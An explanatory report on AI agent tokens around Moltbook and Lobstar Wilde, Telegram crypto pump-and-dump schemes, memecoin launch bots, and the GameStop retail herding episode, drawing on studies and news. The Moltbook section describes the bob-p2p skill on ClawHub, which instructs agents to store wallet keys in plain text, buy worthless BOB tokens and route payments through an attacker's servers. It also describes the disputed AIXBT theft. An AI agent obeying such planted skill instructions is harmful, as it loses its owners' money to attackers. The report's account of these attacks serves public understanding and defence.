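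The 11 treasuries had gained $34.3 million at the last count. Yu and colleagues call this sum paper gains, but their method combines realised and unrealised results. By 30 November 2025 the ai16z treasury held $138,957, down from a peak of $23 million, so much of the gain probably came from tokens that had already left the treasuries. The method counts any token that leaves a treasury as sold, so the figure doesn't show whether the projects received cash or moved the tokens elsewhere.

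Two of the study's three authors work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third works for Ava Labs, which develops a blockchain. Their results are unflattering to the industry, so the conflict of interest matters more for how they interpret the results than for the results themselves. They compare the pattern of gains to that of Ponzi schemes, then attribute it to an immature market rather than to any intention to make users lose money, though blockchain balances can't show which explanation is right.

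### The tokens around Moltbook

Attention returned a year later, when Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Many of its members ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. Screenshots of agents discussing their consciousness and founding a religion about lobsters spread quickly on X.

Traders responded with memecoins. A token called MOLT had risen more than 7,000% by 30 January, according to CoinDesk (2026). DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reports that the token reached a market value of $93 million and then fell by 75%. A second token, MOLTBOOK, came out through BankrBot, an automated token-launching service. Neither token was officially affiliated with Moltbook, although the site's X account reportedly interacted with MOLTBOOK and claimed the trading fees.

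MOLT is an example of AI agents moving a token's price without promoting anything. People on X were sharing stories about the forum, and they could buy a token with a matching name. That could explain the price move even if no agent persuaded anyone to buy.

The agents often wrote about money, though. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted 106,136 English-language posts from the first week or so by the subjects of their titles. Tokens and markets accounted for 18.02%, behind consciousness and identity (30.87%) and building software (21.99%). Some posts described agents hiring one another for tokens such as CLAW and SHELL, and in one an agent said it hoped to be the first to pay its own server bills. In "clawnch", a forum for launching tokens, 71% of posts were about economic activity.

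That 18% soon became an underestimate, because the earlier study's data stopped on 4 February, before token commands surged. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) collected 2.19 million posts over 61 days and classed 62.8% of them as token commands rather than conversation. Most used a system called MBC-20, which outside developers had adapted from a similar one on Bitcoin. An agent posts a one-line command naming a token and an amount. A separate program reads the forum and credits the agent with the tokens, which an agent with a linked wallet can then claim on the Base blockchain. On 9 February, 96% of the 371,221 posts were token commands.

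These commands are weak evidence that agents can create demand. Agents got the tokens by posting rather than buying them, and only 8.2% of the posts received any comments. The 29 or more tokens Ayan counted would have been worth money only if someone outside the system wanted them.

### How much of Moltbook did humans write?

Humans ran many of the accounts on Moltbook. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, the site left its database open to the public, and the security company Wiz found that its 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone who took an agent's access token from the database could post in its name. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots", as Fortune (2026) reports. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same token-minting message posted 2,411 times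 under 136 agent names, and suggests that a small number of operators were using many agents to promote tokens.

Even an agent that posted without supervision was following a human's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that the owner writes files that set the agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. An owner could tell an agent to promote a token and then let it post on its own.

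In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it at arbitrary times would make the intervals irregular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, classifying accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The first account to promote cryptocurrency posted at irregular intervals, which suggests that a person was involved.

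The method is less reliable than those percentages suggest. Regular timing shows that a program was posting on schedule, but it doesn't show that the AI chose the subject. One group of posts about minting CLAW came mostly from accounts with regular timing, and owners would produce the same pattern by giving their agents a standing order to collect tokens. An agent might also post irregularly because little on the site matched its instructions.

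The study's main check on its method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which every account had to log in again. The paper says in one place that human-run accounts came back first, and in another that scheduled agents did, because they needed no manual work. These claims contradict each other, so the shutdown is weaker evidence for the method than the paper claims. The database alone is good evidence that humans steered much of Moltbook, but no one has a good figure for how much of the token promotion they steered.

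### Agents that lost money

Some Moltbook posts were attempts to take money from the agents or their owners. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts as malicious. The largest group of these was a scam offering automated trading signals, which came from two accounts.

A scheme called bob-p2p targeted AI agents as buyers of a token. Agents can add abilities by installing "skills", packages of instructions and code that strangers publish on a site called ClawHub. An account named BobVonNeumann, which was also active on Moltbook, published the bob-p2p skill and presented it as a marketplace for online services. SecurityWeek reports that the skill instructs agents to store the private keys of their Solana wallets in plain text, buy worthless BOB tokens, and send payments through the attacker's servers. The security company Straiker, which uncovered the scheme, describes it as part of a wider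 tactic of inventing agent personalities to win other agents' trust.

ClawHub's own automated check was milder. ClawHub's *Bob P2P* (2026) says the skill fits its stated purpose, but warns that it asks for full authority over a wallet and can spend tokens without clear limits. Both assessments can be true, since a marketplace that accepts only BOB gives every user a reason to buy it. There seems to be no public figure for how much money agents spent on BOB.

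AIXBT is a market-commentary bot on X whose own token, launched through Virtuals, had 421,080 holders in November 2025. On 18 March 2025 an attacker stole from the bot without using its token, reportedly by getting into its control dashboard and queuing two transfers. The bot sent 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*.

AIXBT's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money, according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. The bot's maintainer denied that anyone had tricked the AI and blamed unauthorized access to the dashboard. If the maintainer is right, the software worked as built, and anyone with access to the dashboard could spend the bot's money. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) calls the bot "supposedly autonomous" but reports that the team then moved the wallet's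 keys, which means the team had final control over the money.

Lobstar Wilde had more freedom. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent with OpenClaw and gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in Solana's currency. On 20 February 2026 he announced that its task was to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, gave the agent 5% of the supply, and arranged for it to receive trading fees. The agent began sending small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for help on X.

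One user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent mistakenly sent its entire holding of about 53 million LOBSTAR instead of about $300 worth. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the tokens at $441,000, while ForkLog gives about $250,000. The recipient sold them all within 15 minutes for roughly $40,000. The higher valuation is 11 times the proceeds. In a simple constant-product pool, that gap would mean the recipient sold ten times as many tokens as the pool held before the sale.

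Pash blamed a software crash that had wiped the agent's recent conversation, including the fact that it already owned 5% of the supply, but not its long-term notes. After he restarted it, the agent bought a few tokens to give away, saw a balance of 52 million, and mistook them all for the new purchase. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the technical explanation comes only from Pash. If he is right, this is a rare case of an agent choosing and making a payment without anyone's approval.

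The mistake drew traders to LOBSTAR. Within a day the token's market value reached about $13 million and traders had bought and sold $42 million worth. By the end of the weekend the agent's wallet reportedly held more than $300,000, thanks to trading fees and renewed interest. Fees are a simpler way to profit from attention than selling tokens, because the agent earns them whether people are buying or selling and doesn't have to sell before other holders do. But Lobstar Wilde received them only because the token's creators had named its wallet as the recipient.

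A cap on the size of each payment would have prevented the accident. In June 2026 the crypto exchange Coinbase began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts to trade and make payments within limits the customer sets. *Coinbase Says Let the AI Agents Trade Fartcoin* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Coinbase had yet to add controls on the maximum size of a trade.

### What was left in 2026

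MOLT drew one more burst of attention when Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026. The token jumped 260% to a market value of $12 million, then fell 35%, according to a news feed from the security company CertiK. The purchase gave MOLT's holders no share in the site. An undated price page, Zerion's *Moltbook (MOLT)*, lists the token's total value as $1.41 million, about 98% below its peak. That is less than half its value just before the March jump, so the page probably dates from later in the year.

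LOBSTAR was worth about $11.2 million in the week of the mistaken transfer. Yu and colleagues' count for the wider group of agent tokens stops at the end of February, and no one seems to have repeated it, so holders' losses by December 2026 are unknown.

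## Crypto pump groups and the bots on memecoin platforms

From about 2017, years before anyone gave a language model a wallet, anonymous organisers were running crypto pumps on the messaging app Telegram. They gathered thousands of followers, told them when to be ready, and then named a coin for all of them to buy at once. The announcements have exact times, so researchers can measure a promotion's effect on the price second by second, which nobody can do for Truth Terminal's posts about GOAT.

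### From countdown to collapse

*The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Xu and Livshits, 2018) describes the usual sequence. An organiser opens a channel where only the organiser can post, and advertises it on forums until it has enough members, typically more than 1,000. A few days before the pump, the organiser announces a time and an exchange but not the coin, so that members can move money there. The organiser then posts countdown messages and reminders of past profits. At the set time, the organiser names the coin, often in a picture that software can't easily read, and urges everyone to buy and hold. The price peaks within minutes, sometimes seconds, and then falls as members rush to sell.

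The organiser knows the coin's name before anyone else and can buy while it is cheap, and market data suggest that many do. *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (Li, Shin and Wang, 2025) found that prices typically began to rise several minutes before the announcement, by about 5% on centralised exchanges and 20% on PancakeSwap, an exchange that uses liquidity pools. Some organisers also sell memberships that give early notice of the coin. Xu and Livshits describe a case in which several channels called off a pump because the coin's price had moved unexpectedly, so the organisers must have chosen the coin in advance.

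On 14 November 2018, at least four channels, the largest with 12,333 members, pumped BVB, a dormant coin named after a German football club. The first order went through within a second of the announcement, which suggests a program placed it. The price more than tripled and peaked after 18 seconds. One channel named the coin 19 seconds after the fastest channel did, so members who relied on it had no chance of making money. Within three and a half minutes, the price had fallen below its starting level.

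Trading in the first 15 minutes came to only 1.41 bitcoin, or about $8,000 at the average exchange rate that Xu and Livshits use. The announcement had 1,376 views but there were just 322 trades, so most members were watching without buying.

Pumps on bigger exchanges involve much larger sums. *A new wolf in town?* (Dhawan and Putniņš, 2020) describes one held on Binance in June 2018 by Big Pump Signal, a group with about 63,000 members. In the half hour before the group announced the coin, ChatCoin, traders exchanged about $17,300 worth of it, and the organisers were probably among the buyers. In the half hour afterwards, trading reached $2.69 million. The price peaked 55% above its starting level after about 17 seconds and was back near that level about an hour later.

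The organisers of these pump-and-dumps are unusually open about what they are doing. Most of the channels that Li and colleagues studied have "pump" in their names, and nobody pretends there is good news about the coin. But organisers still mislead members. They don't reveal their own purchases, and their reviews of past pumps usually give only the starting price and the peak, as if members could have bought at one and sold at the other. They also encourage members to talk up the coin to outsiders, who may not know that a pump is under way.

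### What the organisers earned

Three studies estimate the profits. Their samples overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

| Study | Pumps | Effect on the market | Estimated profit for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Livshits | 412, June 2018 to February 2019 | Volume 9 times its earlier level | $1.1 million from 348 of the pumps |
| Dhawan and Putniņš | 355 in about seven months | Price up 65% on average, volume 13.5 times the daily norm | About $6 million in total |
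| Li and colleagues, centralised exchanges | 500 | Price up more than 25% on average, volume up more than 100-fold | About $10,000 per pump |
| Li and colleagues, PancakeSwap | 1,496 | Similar pattern | About $1,300 per pump |

The estimates for centralised exchanges depend on assumptions, because outsiders can't see who owns an account. Xu and Livshits assume that organisers bought just before the pump and were the sellers in every trade until the price peaked. This probably overstates organisers' sales, since quick members also sell before the peak, but organisers who bought earlier may have paid less than assumed. PancakeSwap's trades are public, so Li and colleagues could follow individual wallets. They count anyone who bought before the announcement as an insider, including members who paid for early notice.

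All three studies suggest profits of about $1,000 to $20,000 per pump. Dhawan and Putniņš estimate that people traded about $350 million worth of coins on the days of the pumps in their sample, so the organisers' profits were less than 2% of the amount traded.

The organisers made most of their money on Binance, the largest exchange, even though prices moved less there. Xu and Livshits estimate that the 51 pumps on Binance earned about 2.9 bitcoin each and produced 75% of the profit from all 348 pumps. On Cryptopia, a much smaller exchange, the organisers' return was 57%, compared with 15% on Binance, but they earned only about a quarter of a bitcoin per pump. Shallow liquidity pools are similarly easy to move but yield little profit.

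Among other buyers, only those who bought in the first 20 or 30 seconds and sold again quickly made a profit on average, according to Li and colleagues.

### Why members keep joining

Once the organisers have taken their profit and the exchange has taken its fees, everyone else must lose money on average. Dhawan and Putniņš suggest that two kinds of people would join anyway. Gamblers accept a likely loss for a small chance of a big win, as lottery players do. Overconfident traders think they can sell nearer the peak than everyone else.

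To test the gambling explanation, Dhawan and Putniņš measured how much people used crypto betting services, such as SatoshiDICE, relative to overall crypto activity. They measured overconfidence by past success, because people who win tend to credit their own skill. Both measures predicted participation in pumps, with effects of similar size. The version published in 2023, *A New Wolf in Town?*, reports the same two explanations but gives the period covered by the 355 cases as six months instead of seven.

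These measures describe the market as a whole, so they can't show why any particular person joined. A wave of newcomers to crypto, for example, might increase both betting and pumping. Li and colleagues had better evidence because they followed the same PancakeSwap wallets from one pump to the next. People whose earlier pumps had gone well were more likely to join another, and they lost more when they did, so their early wins look like luck. Li and colleagues think some traders repeat whatever paid off last time. But overconfidence would also bring winners back, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

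Some members may not know the odds. Organisers' selective reviews make pumps look highly profitable to newcomers who read a channel's history. Xu and Livshits found that 168 of the 315 channels that still existed when they checked had been inactive for a month. They suggest that members leave after losing money a few times and that organisers then open a new channel for a fresh audience. But organisers also delete old messages to hide what they have done, so a channel's inactivity doesn't prove that its members learned from their losses.

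### Catching a pump in time

Exchanges can make pumps less common. The number of pumps on Bittrex, a US exchange, dropped sharply after it announced a ban in November 2017. Li and colleagues found that the prices of coins listed on Bittrex rose by 6.3% to 15.1% relative to other coins. In October 2018, the exchange Yobit announced that it would run pumps itself, on coins picked at random. Prices there fell by 12.1% to 15.5% relative to other coins, and trading volume fell by more than a third. These two events are limited evidence that ordinary traders prefer markets without pumps.

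An exchange has very little time to intervene in a pump. In *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) tried to detect pumps from Telegram messages instead of waiting for unusual price movements. They collected and read 283,017 posts from 39 public groups, dated between 2017 and 2023, and found 2,246 pump announcements. Ten groups were responsible for about 70% of the pumps, so an exchange could monitor much of the activity by watching a few channels.

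The faster program, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. It caught about 370 of the 420 announcements in the test data (88%) and missed about 50. It also raised about 150 false alarms, so 71% of its alerts were correct. A slower neural network called BGE-M3 caught 78% of the announcements, and 89% of its alerts were correct. LightGBM scored 0.79 and BGE-M3 scored 0.83 on F1, which combines the two percentages into a score from 0 to 1.

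General-purpose language models were worse at spotting an announcement but much better at working out which coin it named. A simple word-matching program failed on all 420 announcements, partly because some coins have symbols such as FOR and AT, which are also ordinary words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the coin and the exchange right 91% of the time, but it took 14 seconds on average, and BVB's price peaked in 18. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was almost as accurate and took about two seconds. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so a regulator or trader could probably do better now.

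The harder problem is that the main tests let the programs read five messages on either side of each post, and in a live pump the price could peak before the next five arrive. Mahrous and Di Pietro also tried using only earlier messages, but their best score came from including later ones. Their data cover only public groups that schedule pumps in advance. About 11% of the announcements came with an image, which a text-only program can't read. The programs also wouldn't catch a manipulator who makes no announcement.

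### Bots at a memecoin's launch

On Pump.fun, a manipulator can create the coin, buy it first and use software to imitate a crowd. Luo and colleagues looked for four kinds of bot in the trading records and comments of 6,000 memecoins:

- Bundle bots buy in the same block of transactions that creates the coin, before an outsider could react. They spread the creator's holding across wallets that look unrelated.
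- Sniper bots buy within the next five blocks, or about two seconds.
- Bump bots buy and sell the same amount over and over. Every trade puts the coin back on Pump.fun's front page.
- Comment bots post generic hype under the coin.

Bundle bots were active in about a quarter of the projects, and sniper bots were widespread. Neither made much difference to how high a coin's price went or how long its money took to drain away. Luo and colleagues conclude that these bots mainly shift profits from slower traders to faster ones. Coins with bump or comment bots, by contrast, tended to reach higher peaks and last longer.

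That is weaker evidence for the effect of fake attention than it seems, because bot operators may choose coins that are already rising. The study also counts a coin as having comment bots if a language model judges more than one of its comments to be automated, so a popular coin with hundreds of comments is more likely to be counted by chance.

Luo and colleagues also prove that people who automatically copy successful wallets always pay more than the wallets they copy. To see whether copying could still be profitable, they built a system of three AI agents, which judged the wallet, the coin and the timing. All three ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a test on past trades, the wallets it picked earned an average of 14% per coin, and someone copying them would have earned 3%. Copiers lost money with every other method tested. The agents showed some skill at choosing, but most of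 the return still went to the wallets that bought first. The calculation also assumes a single copier, and if many people used the system, they would push up the price for one another.

### How the biggest winners rose

In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, Mongardini and Mei (2025) collected 34,988 memecoins from several blockchains in October 2024 and could track the prices of about 20,000 of them for three months. Prices more than doubled for 707 coins, and 584 of those (82.6%) showed at least one suspicious sign.

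This figure includes coins flagged only for traits such as concentrated ownership, although the study's summary presents it as evidence of artificial growth. Ten wallets that hold more than 30% of a coin could easily manipulate its price, but that doesn't show that they did. Counting only the coins with suspicious trades leaves 311, or 44%.

Most of those trades were wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to make a coin look more actively traded. Sites that track new coins rank them by trading volume, so wash trading can make a coin visible to more people. Mongardini and Mei found strong evidence of wash trading in 282 coins. About half of the 1,014 incidents involved one actor working alone, and the median volume was only $830.

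In 40 coins, someone drove up the price with a tiny purchase from a nearly empty pool. The median amount spent was $54, and in half of these incidents the price rose more than sixfold. Because the pools held so little money to take out, the buyers were presumably trying to produce a price chart that would attract other people's money.

The researchers also found 91 apparent pump-and-dumps in 60 of the coins, with a median price rise of 144% followed by a fall of 56%. They used only prices and volumes to identify them, so some may just reflect a joke that was popular for a day. Mongardini and Mei interpret earlier wash trading or tiny purchases as preparation for the sale. These had occurred in 37 of the 60 coins (62%), compared with 44% of all the coins that doubled. The difference is real but modest, and it doesn't show that the same people were responsible for the earlier trading and the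 pump-and-dumps.

### ANSEM loses 60% in minutes

A large holder can cause as much damage by selling. The Black Bull (ANSEM) is a memecoin linked to the crypto influencer Zion Thomas, known as Ansem. Its market value peaked at $426 million in July 2026. On 24 November Thomas's wallet began to sell, and the price fell by almost 60% within minutes, as Lyon (2026) reports in *Ansem says multimillion-dollar token dump was caused by hack*.

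Lyon reports that the sales brought in $2.15 million. In *Ansem denies involvement in $2.57 million wallet drain*, Baird (2026) puts the figure at $2.57 million and the fall at 55%. The wallet was also selling other memecoins, so ANSEM may account for only part of either sum.

The pool formula gives a rough estimate of the cash supporting the price. In a constant-product pool, sales that cut the price by 60% remove about 37% of the money. If $2.15 million was 37%, the pool held about $5.8 million before the sales began. The true figure would be higher if other holders were selling too, and lower if much of the $2.15 million came from other coins. Either way, it was a tiny fraction of the $426 million the coin was supposedly worth in July.

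Thomas says he was hacked. He had stored the wallet's private key on Bullpen, a trading platform he co-founded, and Bullpen says an attacker got in through an old system connected to his account and those of 18 other early testers. Some analysts doubt that he was hacked. One had identified another wallet as Thomas's a year earlier. He pointed out that this wallet, which had been inactive, sent money to the wallet that later received the proceeds about an hour before the selling started. Another analyst said that thieves normally move stolen coins before selling them.

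Some evidence also supports Thomas's claim that he was hacked. The seller made 789 transactions, which suggested to one trader that someone had taken over a logged-in account without having the wallet's key. The investigator ZachXBT, who had previously accused Thomas of promoting coins to his followers in something like a pump-and-dump, thought Thomas would have cashed out more discreetly. The dispute was still unresolved on 30 November, when ANSEM was worth $17 million, according to *Ansem pauses Discord server after blaming hack for token sales* (Lyon, 2026). It made no difference to the other holders who had sold, because the money had left the pool either way.

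### Which of these jobs software already does

Programs already do much of the trading. They buy coins at launch, hide who owns them, fake their trading volume and post comments about them. Xu and Livshits trained a program to predict which coin a group was about to pump, mostly from the coin's size and its price movements in the preceding hours. In a final test on 60 pumps, it picked nine coins, all of which were pumped. A trader who bought them and captured half of each price rise would have made a 60% return, but this was a gain of only 0.96 bitcoin, or about $5,500, over two and a half months. Larger purchases would have moved the price and might have led the organisers to cancel the pump.

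Most of these programs follow fixed rules and don't need a language model. People still seem to have done the rest, including starting the groups, recruiting members and choosing the coins. None of these studies describes an AI agent that ran a pump from start to finish, but language models can write countdowns and success stories, and networks of AI-run accounts can post them in bulk.

Skill at trading seems to matter less than buying early. Insiders on PancakeSwap averaged a 152% return because they bought before anyone else knew the coin's name, and skill would not have helped the BVB buyers who heard about the coin at its peak. But buying early is not enough, since most coins launched on Pump.fun attract hardly any money.

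Li and colleagues found that larger groups tend to earn their organisers more. Larger groups also tend to choose larger coins, whose prices move less in percentage terms while more money changes hands. This may be why Xu and Livshits found that announcements with more views went with slightly smaller price rises. Their figures for Binance and Cryptopia show the same combination of smaller percentage moves and more money changing hands.

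An AI agent could therefore match the organisers' trading fairly easily and still make very little, because it would also need followers who buy within seconds of being told to. The largest channel in the BVB pump had more than 12,000 members, but the organisers attracted only about $8,000 of trading and couldn't have kept all of it.

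## GameStop and the herding of retail investors

Almost 900,000 accounts traded GameStop shares on a single day in late January 2021. Crypto pumps need an organiser, but no one had set a time for this trading. Many of the account owners had read about the stock on an online forum, where one amateur investor had been posting about it for more than a year.

The GameStop episode was a case of retail herding, in which many small investors buy the same asset within a short period. It shows that online messages can help cause very large moves in a listed stock's price. But GameStop was an unusual stock even before the herding began, and most stocks that people promote online don't behave like it.

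### January 2021

GameStop is an American chain of video game shops, and by 2020 its customers were increasingly downloading their games. In *GameStop*, a master's thesis that reconstructs the episode, Catheline (2022) reports that the company's share price fell from about $45 at the end of 2015 to between $3 and $5 in mid-2020.

Many hedge funds expected GameStop's stock to fall further and sold it short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. If the price rises instead, the seller must put up more collateral or buy the shares back at a loss, and the loss has no upper limit. Whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again, so traders can sell the same share short more than once. By January 2021 they had sold short about 140% of the GameStop shares available for public trading. According to Catheline, short positions above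 100% had occurred only 15 times in the 2010s.

Since 2019, Keith Gill, an amateur investor who posted as Roaring Kitty, had been buying GameStop call options, which gave him the right to buy shares at a fixed price. He regularly published his positions and argued that new games consoles and online sales would revive the company. Some members of WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum devoted to risky trades, followed his example. Others were more interested in a possible short squeeze. If enough people bought the stock and refused to sell, the short sellers would have to bid against one another for the few shares left.

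On 11 January Ryan Cohen, an investor known for the online pet shop Chewy, joined GameStop's board, and the share price began to climb. Citron Research, a firm betting against the stock, gave the forum's users an opponent when it called the people buying GameStop "the suckers at this poker game".

| Date | GameStop's share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | About $17 on average | |
| 12 January 2021 | $20 at the close | The day after Cohen's appointment |
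| 20 January | $39.12 at the close | |
| 25 January | $77 at the close | More than 175 million shares change hands |
| 26 January | Nearly double the day before | Elon Musk tweets "Gamestonk!!" after the close, with a link to the forum |
| 27 January | $347.51 at the close | |
| 28 January | $483 at its highest | Robinhood and other brokers restrict buying |
| 2 February | Below $100 at the close | |
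| 5 February | Below $68 | |

Robinhood, a trading app popular with new investors, stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other stocks on 28 January but still let them sell. *GameStop report from SEC sheds new light on meme stock mania* (Harty, 2021) reports the SEC staff's finding that Robinhood did this after clearinghouses demanded much more collateral from brokers because the price was so volatile. Clearinghouses guarantee trades until they settle, which then took two days. Many customers had suspected that hedge funds arranged the restriction. Robinhood raised money and eased the limits the next day. The price rose again, then collapsed.

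GameStop's share price didn't fall all the way back to its level before the surge. It was about $45 on 23 February 2021, returned to around $350 on 10 March, and was still between $100 and $150 in the first half of 2022.

Some small investors profited from the rise, but so did some hedge funds and company executives. Melvin Capital, a fund with a large short position, lost more than half the value of its investments and closed in 2022. Other funds bought during the rise, and two of them, Senvest and Mudrick, made hundreds of millions of dollars on GameStop and the cinema chain AMC. Executives at some of the companies whose shares rose sold their own shares at the inflated prices. Forum members who bought late and held on as a protest often lost heavily.

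### Short sellers, options and ordinary buyers

In an October 2021 report on the episode, SEC staff listed five factors that came together in GameStop: large price moves, large changes in volume, heavy short selling, frequent mentions on Reddit and wide press coverage (SEC, 2021). They ranked the causes of the rise but did not estimate what percentage of it each one explained.

The staff concluded that short sellers buying shares back had probably pushed the price up, and had accounted for much of the net buying during some of the sharpest jumps. Over the whole period, though, these purchases were a small part of all buying. The price also kept rising after they peaked, and stayed high for weeks. The staff wrote that "it was the positive sentiment, not the buying-to-cover" that sustained the price.

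The staff found no evidence of a gamma squeeze. In a gamma squeeze, investors buy call options, and the dealers who sell them buy the stock to protect themselves, which pushes up its price. Trading in GameStop options grew from $58.5 million on 21 January to $2.4 billion on 27 January, but most of the increase came from put options, which are rights to sell, and dealers were buying calls rather than selling them.

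Joshua Mitts of Columbia Law School and five co-authors disputed both findings in *An Academic Critique of the SEC’s GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Their best point is that the staff's data began on 24 December 2020. The staff worked out each trader's position from trades after that date, so a fund that had sold GameStop short in the autumn would have appeared to have no short position. Mitts and his colleagues instead used records of borrowed shares being returned to lenders. Catheline reports that they estimated short sellers' purchases at more than 20% of trading volume on 28 and 29 January.

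Mitts and his colleagues also argued that puts can push a price up. A dealer who sells a put usually shorts some of the stock to hedge. If the stock then rises, the put is less likely to pay out, and the dealer buys back some of those shares. So the split between puts and calls can't rule out a gamma squeeze, though they could not say how large any squeeze was.

Their criticism weakens the staff's estimate of short covering more than it weakens the overall conclusion. Even if short covering made up 20% of volume, most of the buying came from people who did not have to buy. Short covering may still have caused a larger share of the price rise, because a short seller who has run out of collateral will pay almost any price. Many ordinary buyers also wanted the stock because they expected a squeeze, and a memo from the US House Financial Services Committee describes small investors as having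 planned and carried one out. Catheline calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy, which seems right, because the short positions forced some buying and gave other investors a reason to expect the price to rise.

### Did the forum lead the market or follow it?

According to *Wisdom of the Crowds or Ignorance of the Masses?* (Semenova, Gorduza and colleagues, 2023), 750,000 people with $1,000 each could have bought every GameStop share available to trade at the early January price of $17.25. The difficulty was getting them to buy at the same time.

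*The dynamics of the Reddit collective action* (Desiderio, Aiello and colleagues, 2024) examines when online discussion of GameStop began to predict trading in the stock. It counts mentions on WallStreetBets and Twitter hour by hour, and tests whether they helped to predict the next hour's trading volume beyond what past volume already predicted. Reddit mentions did not help before 13 January. From then until 27 January they did, and they predicted volume about three times as well as volume predicted them. The effect disappeared after Musk's tweet, presumably because a much larger public was now trading.

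This is good evidence that posting on the forum preceded trading over those two weeks. It doesn't prove that the posts caused the trading, because news such as Cohen's appointment could have prompted people to post first and buy an hour later. The test also covers only the amount of trading, not whether the price rose or fell. Forum members did have substantial money in the stock. Desiderio and colleagues found that the holdings shown in members' account screenshots alone came to at least 1% of GameStop's market value on average.

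Across all stocks, sentiment on the forum mostly followed prices. Semenova and colleagues collected posts from 2012 to 2022 and trained a language model to label each one as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about a stock. The model was right 69% of the time. A trader who acted on each of the 199,104 posts that discussed only one stock would have lost about 1.8% on average by the next day. On the day of the post, the same strategy would have gained about 2.4%, so members were usually reacting to a move that had already happened. These averages weight every post equally, so the most heavily discussed stocks count the most.

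The researchers then tested whether changes in the forum's mood helped to predict returns for the 22 most popular stocks. They found convincing evidence for only five: GameStop, AMC, BlackBerry, Nokia and Snap. The first four were part of the January 2021 frenzy.

Longer research posts had a better record for a while. *Place Your Bets?* (Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues, 2024) found that before the GameStop squeeze, these posts predicted both returns and news about companies' cash flows. An early draft covered 1,878 posts from 2018 to 2020 and, according to LeCompte's summary, found a gain of 3.92% in the month after a recommendation to buy. After the squeeze, the posts lost their predictive power. Far more of them emphasised attention-grabbing stocks or pressure on the price, and quality declined mostly in those posts. The forum's success seems to have attracted people who wanted another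 GameStop and who made its advice worse.

Buz and de Melo (2021), in *Should You Take Investment Advice From WallStreetBets?*, are more positive. They found that a portfolio of the forum's most popular stocks grew by about 200% in three years. But a three-year gain is weak evidence that the forum's posts moved prices, since members may have been good at picking companies that were already doing well.

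Timing is the harder problem for anyone hoping to profit from a crowd. *Social contagion and asset prices* (Semenova and Winkler, 2021) found that talk about a stock on WallStreetBets spreads faster and faster, peaks and then dies away, like an epidemic. A promoter would have to sell near the peak without knowing when it would come.

### What happens after a herd forms

GameStop is one extreme case. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studied thousands of smaller cases among Robinhood's customers, about half of whom were first-time investors. Until August 2020, the app published how many of its users held each stock, and a website called Robintrack saved the figures roughly every hour from May 2018.

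For each day, the researchers took the stocks that at least 100 users already held and ranked them by the percentage increase in holders. They called the top 0.5% herding episodes, which gave them 4,884 episodes, or about nine a day. In a typical episode, the number of users holding the stock grew by 1,100, to about 2,500. The price rose by 14% on average that day, mostly at the opening of trading, so in many cases the price jump probably came first and attracted the buyers. About a third of the stocks had instead fallen sharply.

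Over the next 20 trading days, the stocks did 4.7% worse than the market on average, and almost two-thirds of them lost ground. The bigger the herd, the worse the result:

| Increase in holders in one day | Number of episodes | Average return over the next month, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | More than 20,000 | −1.8% |
| Top 0.5% each day | 4,884 | −4.7% |
| At least 750% | 45 | −19.6% |

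Prices that jump often fall back even without Robinhood. When Barber and colleagues adjusted for this, the loss in the first five days shrank from about 3.5% to between 2.6% and 2.9%. The losses occurred only in companies worth less than $1 billion, where a crowd of small investors can plausibly affect the price. Both results suggest that herds push prices up temporarily. If the later fall is a fair measure of that effect, a typical herd raised the price by only a few per cent.

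Robinhood's app influenced which stocks its users bought. Its "Top Movers" list showed the 20 stocks with the largest percentage changes that day, mixing rises and falls, whereas most financial websites list them separately. Robinhood's users bought the big fallers about as eagerly as the big risers, while other small investors strongly preferred the risers.

Robinhood left companies worth less than $300 million off the list, which allowed a sharper test. Barber and colleagues compared companies just above and just below that cutoff whose prices had moved by similar amounts. Those above it attracted noticeably more buyers. The researchers found no such difference around $250 million, where companies on both sides were left off the list.

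A small change in what people see can redirect their money, even when they learn nothing new about the company. Pump.fun's bump bots exploit this cheaply, but getting a $300 million company onto a list of the day's 20 biggest movers would cost far more, and faking the trades would be illegal. Whoever designs the list can steer buyers much more easily by changing it.

### One image in May 2024, and the rallies since

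After about three years of silence, Gill's account on X posted a single image in May 2024, and GameStop's shares finished that Monday 75% higher, according to ASIS International's *Stock Memes Highlight Threats to Financial Systems* (2024). Several other stocks that had been favourites in 2021 also rose. The image contained no argument about the company, and no one had yet confirmed that Gill was still running the account.

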